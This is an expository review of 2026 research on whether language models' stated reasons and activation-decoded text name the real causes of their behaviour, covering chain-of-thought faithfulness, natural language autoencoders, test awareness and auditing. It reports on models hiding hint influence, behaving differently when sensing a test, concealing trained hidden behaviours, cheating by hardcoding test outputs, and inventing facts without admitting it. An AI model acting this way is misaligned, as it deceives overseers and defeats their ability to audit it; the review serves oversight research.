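A reason that a model writes after its answer can't have caused that answer, but it may still describe what did. Models often write their reasoning first, in a *chain of thought*, and this text can affect the answer. Whether the text names the cause is therefore a separate question from whether the answer depends on the text. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calls the first explanatory faithfulness and the second causal faithfulness.

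An answer can depend entirely on a chain of thought that never names the cause. In the loan example, the sentence about religion may have changed how the model described the debt ratio, and that description may then have led to the decision. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tests for this with chains of thought in which a model reached the answer that a misleading cue suggested, without mentioning the cue. It copies the first part of each one into a prompt without the cue and lets the model continue. If the model still moves towards the suggested answer, the copied text must carry the cue's influence.

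*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on a model's activations before it had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint, and they did so as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. This is one reason researchers are interested in text decoded from activations. But the probes don't show that the reasoning had no effect, since a model may lean towards the hint from the start and still need the text to reach its answer.

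How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning seems to vary with the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which the dependence was stronger on problems that needed more computation and in models trained specifically to reason. Larger models without such training tended to produce answers that didn't rely on what they had written. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer for a hard calculation than for a hiring decision, which the model could probably make without writing anything.

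### Tests of reasoning models

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, but this training hasn't stopped them from omitting causes. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary counterpart on loan decisions. Both models mentioned about 97% of the tested concepts often enough to rule them out as hidden influences, and both had the same number of unmentioned biases, though not the same ones.

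*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 reasoning models from eight families, including some of the largest open models, on prompts that contained a cue about somebody's preference. Among the answers that followed the cue, the paper counted how many had a chain of thought that stated the decision to follow it. Such statements were less common when the cue was implicit. They were also less common when the cue came from a tool, such as a search result, than when the same words came from the user. The tool result is worrying for anyone who supervises agents by reading their reasoning, because agents read a lot of text from tools. For one family of models, allowing more reasoning made the statements more common but didn't close either gap.

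These measurements can vary greatly with the wording of the cue. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro received cues that suggested a wrong value. With one wording, it followed the cue in all 12 cases. With another, it followed the cue in none of 4 cases, instead working out the right value and explicitly rejecting the cue. The samples are too small to estimate a general rate, but they show that testing only one wording could make a model look very dependent on cues or not dependent at all.

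A test that keeps only correct answers would discard all 12 cases in which the model followed the wrong cue. It would keep the cases in which the cue was right, where it is much harder to tell whether the model used the cue or solved the problem.

### Can training make the reasons faithful?

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation for accurate self-reports can also apply to a model, because both its choices and its reports can follow common sense. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests this may be why even fairly small models described their own choices better than chance. To rule it out, the researchers trained models to choose as 100 invented characters with random preferences, which common sense can't predict. Only a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) reported these preferences faithfully. Its faithfulness had risen to 0.83 late in training,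 although nobody had trained it to report its preferences.

Cheah and colleagues trained for faithfulness directly. They wanted a model to mention a factor if and only if that factor had changed its answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a single word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and record the new answer.
3. Show the model the changed question together with its new answer, and ask for an explanation.
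4. Reward the explanation if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that didn't.

In one illustration, a model has to explain why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" to the description changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention "secretly", while one that still praised Jordan's generosity would not reflect what changed the answer.

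The researchers scored each model by the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. Half the insertions in their data had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them, or never did, would score zero. Before training, the scores were near zero. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.536 for inserted words and 0.664 for hints, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.404 and 0.607. If wrong mentions and wrong omissions were equally common, a score of 0.664 would mean the model was right about 83% of the time, and 0.404 about 70%. The best score on question sets kept out of training was 0.691.

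The skill carried over to new questions much better than to new kinds of influence. Llama scored only 0.178 on hints after training on inserted words. Training on hints didn't help it with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. So an auditor who wants a model to disclose the effect of an applicant's religion couldn't rely on training it on random adverbs.

The researchers also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned this fairly well, but their explanations still tended to say that the inserted word had no effect. The paper reports the same two scores for hints, 0.664 and 0.607, in both experiments. Such exact agreement is unlikely, so one pair may be a reporting error.

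Cheah and colleagues caution that they based the rewards on which insertions mattered to the model's answers before training, and those answers may have changed during training. Some of the improvement could come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old records of which insertions mattered. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives some reason to think that outdated records need not ruin the result. Its models learned from fixed explanations, and as their behaviour changed, their own explanations described the new behaviour better than the training examples did.

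The reward also covers only the inserted factor, so a model could mention "secretly" when it should and give false causes in the rest of its explanation without losing any reward. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no insertion. This leaves less room for false causes but also gives a reader less to check.

### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the usual tests, which change the input and see how the output changes, don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves. One of their reasons is that the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. Another is that a change as small as a missing comma can alter an answer, so an altered answer may have nothing to do with the concept the researchers meant to change.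 The tests also assume each part of the input affects the output independently. And a model may answer from what it learned in training, whatever the prompt contains.

Better experiments can meet the first two objections. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question, and Yang and colleagues made harmless edits to medical questions, which show how much an answer changes when only the wording does. Independence is a harder problem. If either of two facts is enough to produce an answer, as with the street model that accepted a bicycle or a car, removing only one would leave the answer unchanged, and a correctly named reason would be mistaken for a false one. Changing several concepts together can reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

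The last objection is weaker. If a model names a fact in the prompt as its reason but would have given the same answer from memory, the explanation is wrong about where the answer came from. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that one can read such a result as evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

They also doubt that a model has access to the process behind its answers. The training results show that a model's reports can track causes that common sense wouldn't suggest. That is enough for an auditor, even though the results don't settle whether models introspect.

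Other researchers ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) shows a second model a question and the first model's answer, with or without its explanation, and has it predict the answers to related questions. The value of the explanation is the resulting gain in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

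The paper concludes that self-explanations help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that they also help human readers, but how much depended on how the researchers constructed the related questions. This matters when an explanation omits a cause. "The debt ratio was too high" may help a reader predict what happens when the ratio changes, but it doesn't help when only the applicant's religion changes.

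An explanation can also be tested as a prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompting models to use rationales made their edits smaller and closer to what people consider relevant, but less likely to change the decision, so resemblance to a human explanation was a poor guide to faithfulness.

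Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether an explanation helps people act well. They suggest treating it as an argument that a doctor, for example, can weigh regardless of how the model arrived at it. This works less well when the model makes the decision instead of the doctor, as they partly recognize when they say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A rejected loan applicant who is told that their debt ratio was too high may spend a year paying off debt, even though the model would have approved them at the same ratio if a sentence about religion in the application had been different.

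## Does text decoded from a model's activations name the cause of its behaviour?

A model that leaves the real cause of its behaviour out of its written reasons may still represent it in its activations. A *natural language autoencoder* turns activations into readable text, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it to check Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

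### How the text is produced

An autoencoder of this kind has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study.

1. Researchers run the model on some text and record its activations at one word and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. The *verbalizer* receives these activations in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
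3. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and estimates the original activations.
4. Training makes the reconstructor's estimates more accurate and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate estimates.

Write h for the activations, scaled to length 1, z for the description and R(z) for the estimate. The basic reward is

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖²

which is highest when the estimate is closest to the original. Researchers report the quality of the rebuilding as the share of the variation in activations that the estimates capture. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

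This reward doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries from another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage. Later training penalized the verbalizer for drifting from this style. Without the first stage, some early runs produced garbled text even as the rebuilding improved. So the descriptions read like an account of a model's thinking partly because the verbalizer learned to write that way.

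### How a false description can earn a high reward

The verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle that the passage didn't mention. A constructed example shows how training can reward this kind of error. Suppose the activations have one direction for Korean history and one for historical writing in general, and this passage produces (0.8, 0.6). From the description "a historical record", the reconstructor might estimate (0, 1), which is a squared distance of 0.80 from the actual activations. Adding the false reference to the chronicle might change the estimate to (0.6, 0.8) and reduce the squared distance to 0.08. A true mention of Korea could reduce it just as much, but the reward wouldn't favor the true mention over the false one.

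Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions and measured how much less accurately the reconstructor rebuilt the activations. Deleting true claims reduced accuracy more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text reduced it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The autoencoder describes the model's activations in text, then rebuilds the activations from that text. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, one at a time, and found that the rebuilding clearly depended on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. The rebuilding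 still worked when the descriptions were paraphrased but failed when their content words were hidden, which suggests that it relied on the gist of a description.

False statements can also become a private code. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories in which every fact was known, and their reconstructors came to rely on certain false statements. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse.

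Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem goes beyond invented details. They imagine a description that first reports that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", then interprets the state as a decision to deliver bad news gently. The first part may be enough to identify the activations. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reward only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activations. Suppressing the state and checking whether bad news becomes blunter would test the original claim, but the training never does this. The argument shows that accurate reconstruction is not evidence that claims about a state's function are true, though it doesn't show that such claims are usually false.

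### Claims without support in the source text

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split descriptions from four released autoencoders for open models into single claims and had a language model compare each claim with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it.

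The same descriptions were good for prediction. A judge that saw only the description correctly identified properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense, in 79% to 86% of cases, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates in 97% to 99% of cases. One example shows how both results are possible. The source text gave a musician's stage name, Jonn Hart, and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but offered several wrong ones, including "Kristopher Ellis".

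Descriptions also contain information about more than the topic. Lek and colleagues paired closely related texts that give different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and compared their descriptions. Early in training, the judge was typically two to three times as confident in the correct answer when given the description of the correct text as when given the description of the other text. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio rose to between three and eleven.

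Unsupported claims and writing faults became more common over the same period. When Lek and colleagues repeated the standard training on three open models, a combined index of the two rose as rebuilding improved (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Any two quantities that grow during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better rebuilding requires more false claims. In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat.

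Most of the unsupported claims probably don't come from the reward. In the repeated runs, it raised their share by at most about 11 percentage points, to around 80%, so most claims must already have lacked support after the first stage of training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, tested the influence of that stage by starting some autoencoders on implausible descriptions, such as one that presents a baking recipe as a text about dogs. Lek and colleagues report that autoencoders started on different descriptions rebuilt activations similarly well, although their final descriptions differed in plausibility.

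Checking a description against the source text doesn't establish whether it is true of the model's computation. If a model reads the first line of a couplet and already plans to end the second with "rabbit", a description of that plan may be correct although nothing in the text supports it. Conversely, a description of a loan application could correctly mention the debt ratio even though religion decided the outcome. The high rate of unsupported claims is a reason to distrust the details, but a lower rate wouldn't show that the descriptions name causes.

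#### A reward for ruling out alternatives

Lek and colleagues also found that the standard reward overlooks some useful information. Many different activations can lead to the same description, and the reconstructor has to give one estimate for all of them. Its lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of those activations. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). A description that correctly narrows them to right or left still leaves an average of zero. The error stays at 2, just as it would without a description, so the verbalizer gains nothing.

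An alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations along with the verbalizer's description, and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy points up and to the right, so the true activations could be either "up" or "right". If the description rules out "up", the reconstructor can recover "right". Training rewards the verbalizer for helping in this way across a range of noise levels.

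| Model | Training | Claims without support | Text properties identified | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Standard | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

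The descriptions remained about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't check claims against the text either. Lek and colleagues caution that the runs also differed in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

### How the developers use the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain invented details. They read the descriptions for themes, which the source text supports more often than it supports specific details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words. They then test the resulting hypothesis by another method.

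An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Descriptions decoded from its activations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions had also referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

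The researchers also tested a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two estimates. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Other completions were odd or only partly coherent.

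The edit may just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the decoded description, then steering with the resulting difference, produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering may have worked like a new instruction. They think the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but leaves open whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

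### Awareness of a test, or of an artificial prompt?

This ambiguity matters most when developers want to know whether a model has noticed that they are testing it. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the decoded text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

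Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should affect that belief. For each transcript, they decoded the activations at 50 random positions in the response and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

- *Tests and ordinary use.* More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, two counted as aware, and both were about designing tests.
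- *Steering.* The researchers calculated a direction from the difference between a prompt announcing a test and a matched prompt. Adding it raised the measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- *Realistic prompts.* They rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within the noise.

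Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they object to calling it a belief about being tested. A state that tracks only how artificial a prompt looks would respond to all three changes in the same way. Exam questions look more artificial than everyday requests, and rewriting them realistically makes them look less artificial.

The steering check is harder to dismiss because its direction came from a statement about testing, not from a difference in formatting. But a prompt that announces a test may itself seem artificial, and the direction would then represent both testing and artificiality, just as a "car" vector can also represent bicycles. The verbalizer may also just be describing whatever direction the researchers add, which wouldn't show what the model represents without steering.

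Some of the published examples support the objection. The phrase "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness of a test. (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.) But a model could recognize the style of a question without believing it is being tested. The researchers themselves found it difficult to separate references to a test from descriptions of a task's format.

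If a model declines to blackmail someone because it believes the situation is a test, it might behave differently in a real one, but if it only registers unusual wording, that may have no bearing on its decision. Researchers could distinguish the two with prompts in which only one is present, such as an ordinary-looking request that openly announces a test, or an exam question from a student who wants help with homework.

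Šekrst and Geld add that the developers' advice to confirm findings by other methods is hardest to follow in cases like this, where the tool is most needed. They also criticize Anthropic's public announcement for presenting the method as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, which they say suggests more than the technical paper establishes.

### Can the text show that a hint misled the model?

Researchers can check a claimed cause if they can rerun the model without it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with misleading hints. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions in a row to Qwen3-8B. A black square marked the correct answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. If the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the hint and asked again. The hint had influenced the model if the model now answered correctly,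 but not if it gave the same wrong answer.

They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge read the text decoded at the final square and estimated the probability that the hint had changed the answer. In both kinds of case, the prompt contained a misleading mark and the model answered wrongly, so a description of only the prompt and the answer wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. In an earlier test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had asked only whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the prompt.

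The score for detecting the hint's influence improved only during the first 100 rounds of training. Giving the verbalizer activations from many layers and from earlier words didn't improve it, although this did help with several other tasks.

*Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (jaisood) reports an audit of two released autoencoders that measured the same gap. The AUC for identifying the model's answer from the decoded text was 0.992, and the AUC for identifying the direction of the pressure on it was 0.814. For whether the pressure had changed the answer, the AUC was only 0.601, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

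Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This is plausible because the activations come from one run, while the effect of a hint is the difference between a run with the hint and a run without it. But Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes predicted from activations whether a model would use a hint, so in some settings the activations do contain this information and the verbalizer may fail to express it.

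Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims about the source text and penalized false ones during a final 50 rounds of training. The claims became substantially more accurate, but the text was no better at revealing the influence of hints. Applying this reward throughout training had made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the reward throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting".

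The method did better at revealing information that the model couldn't report. Qwen3-8B usually guessed a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from the decoded text than from the original. In another test, the model invented facts because of a broken tool and didn't admit it, and the text decoded from those passages could include phrases such as "mock license records". These results concern what a model represents, which may not have caused its behaviour.

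### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

The hint test involves one kind of cause that the researchers chose in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system for finding more varied causes, mostly in real conversations. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

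In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short program containing a function with the parameters "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked other language models to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Each predictor read the original conversation, either alone or with one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, labelled sparse autoencoder features, or an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the predictors' AUC on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma.

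| Predictor | Conversation only | With language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder | With activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The decoded text usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6%) of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of the edits that had no effect.

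One mistake shows how decoded text can suggest the wrong cause. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The decoded text referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen the channel because it was famous. But xqc appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the agent changed that setting, Gemma stopped choosing xqc. Without the decoded text, the predictor had noticed the default and leaned slightly towards the right answer.

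In another case, the text helped. Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The decoded text contained nothing about this limitation, so the predictor correctly doubted that a reminder about what chatbots do would change the recommendation. But the text generally made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict "no effect", and some of the successes may come from this tendency. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% for edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% for edits that had one.

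The predictors could read activations but not change them, so the result doesn't apply to steering with an edited description. It also contrasts with an earlier success by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who tested the method on a model trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Auditing agents with a language autoencoder could discover this motive without seeing the training data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted motives are easier to find because they appear in the decoded text as something unrelated to the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is often one detail of the prompt among many.

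The developers recommend using the method to suggest hypotheses, which doesn't require it to predict the effects of edits. To test this use, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which decoded text had suggested a cause, including the Russian answer and the rabbit rhyme. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are few, and the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. Even so, a reviewer can often get similar suggestions by describing the behaviour to a language model, without decoding any activations.

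## How can a reviewer tell a named cause from the real one?

A reviewer may have several possible causes from concept scores, decoded text or a language model's guesses, but still has to find out which one is right. Many explanation tools leave the reviewer to look at the explanation and judge whether the model seems sound. People are poor at this, even when they know what to look for.

### What people can see in an explanation

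Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and in training it appeared only on images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They classed a model as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the shortcut's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved for every shortcut.

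They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

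| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the people who saw concept scores clearly rejected it when warned. But they also gave the sound model a lower rating when warned, so the gap between the two models' ratings was still one point. The warning may have made them stricter in general rather than better at telling the models apart, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

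A reviewer who uses concept scores also has to test the shortcut itself as a concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between the scores of sound and faulty models. Testing for the shortcut directly worked for the tag and the stripes but not for the blurred background.

Testing every concept a reviewer can think of would produce a long list, and people handle long lists badly. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts on a list were present in a photograph, then to guess which of four scenes a classifier had predicted. Participants recognized 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 entries, 61.0% with 16 and 56.8% with 32. The median time per photograph rose from 17 to 46 seconds. Their guesses were right about 64% of the time at every list length, compared with 60% for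 people who saw only example images.

The researchers based their recommended limit of 32 concepts mostly on participants' stated preferences. Most participants (82%) chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The study didn't measure recognition on lists longer than 32, and most of the decline in recognition had already happened by 16, so a reviewer has good reason to stay well below the limit.

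Even a correct and simple explanation often fails to convey the cause. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves that a simulated classifier had sorted by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. They highlighted the stretch and controlled how much of the highlighting was in the right place. Participants had to predict the classifier's decisions, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. They averaged 69.0% when the highlighting was fully correct, 62.5% when 85% of it was correct, 54.4% at 70%, and 52.5% at 55%.

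With fully correct highlighting, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The others described something else, such as a trend, or reported no pattern. Some may have known the rule without being able to put it into words, but accurate prediction is still weak evidence that a label is right, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Confidence is even weaker evidence, since 37% of the group with the least accurate highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

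A bad explanation can also be worse than none. In experiments with 1,150 participants, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

### AI agents as reviewers

AI agents have some of the same difficulties. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess it. The reviewer was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour.

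The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only converse with the model. The most useful additional tool had another model write many different openings for the model under review to continue. This tool also relied only on outputs, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

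In many of the failures, the agents had useful evidence but didn't identify the cause from it. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described exactly this, but the agents called it sycophancy, which looks similar. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding.

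Steering the models towards honesty lowered the agents' success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agents pursued these false leads.

The tools helped most when the agent turned a clue into a specific question. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when asked about particular laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, which led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the tools that used only outputs did better, with 15 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the difficulty to shrink as agents improve.

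### A test procedure

An explanation is therefore more useful for suggesting possible causes than for establishing the actual one. A reviewer who can run the model can test these possible causes by combining checks that researchers have mostly used separately.

1. *Write down rival labels.* Include an associated feature, a lookalike and, for a decision, the reason that everyone would expect. Do this before looking at any test results, so that the results can't shape the list.
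2. *Find inputs on which the rivals predict different results.* Images that resemble the strongest examples but barely activate the unit, as in contrastive labeling, are a good place to look.
3. *Vary the rival features separately.* Prepare versions with both features, with each one alone and with neither.
4. *Intervene.* Edit the input instead of collecting different inputs, so that the background stays the same. If the model's activations are accessible, also set the unit to the value it has without the feature and see whether the output changes.
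5. *Compare with matched random changes.* Repaint another patch of the same size, paraphrase the same number of words, or push the activations equally far in a random direction.
6. *Repeat the test on data where the association is broken.*
7. *Run the same procedure on a model with a planted shortcut, and on one without it.* If it misses the planted shortcut or finds one in the sound model, its result for the model under review means little.

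Researchers can carry out the last two steps for text with *Bias in Bios*, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reverses the association between the two in its test set, where everyone has the less common gender for their profession, so gender always misleads a classifier that relies on it. It also gives a quarter of the training biographies the wrong profession label, because otherwise words specific to a profession would be such good evidence that the classifier might hardly need gender.

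*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) plants a gender shortcut of a chosen strength in a classifier that separates attorneys from paralegals. Where the collection has too few biographies of men or women in one profession, an editing system changes the gender in existing ones. The 291 paralegal biographies in the test set are those the system could write as a man's, as a woman's and without gender. A reviewer could plant the shortcut at several strengths to find the weakest one that the procedure still detects.

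### Spider or web?

In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer tests a unit like the one that earlier labeling methods called "spider" because spiders appear in almost all of its strongest images. The reviewer takes 50 photographs of a spider on its web and erases the spider, the web or both with an image editor. The reviewer also repaints a patch of background as large as the spider and adds 50 photographs of cracked windows as possible lookalikes.

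| Version | "Spider" predicts | "Web" predicts | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider and web | High | High | 8.2 |
| Spider only | High | Low | 0.9 |
| Web only | Low | High | 7.6 |
| Neither | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| Spider and web, background patch repainted | High | High | 7.7 |
| Cracked window | Low | Low | 6.9 |

The original photographs fit both labels, but the edited ones show that "spider" is clearly wrong. Erasing the web lowers the activation by 7.3 when the spider is present and by 7.2 when it isn't. Erasing the spider lowers it by only 0.6 with the web present and 0.5 without it. Repainting some background also lowers it by 0.5, so the spider's small effect may come from the editing itself.

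"Web" is a better label, but the cracked windows activate the unit almost as strongly as webs do. A label such as "thin lines spreading from a centre" would cover both. If that label is right, photographs of bicycle wheels should also activate the unit, which the reviewer can test.

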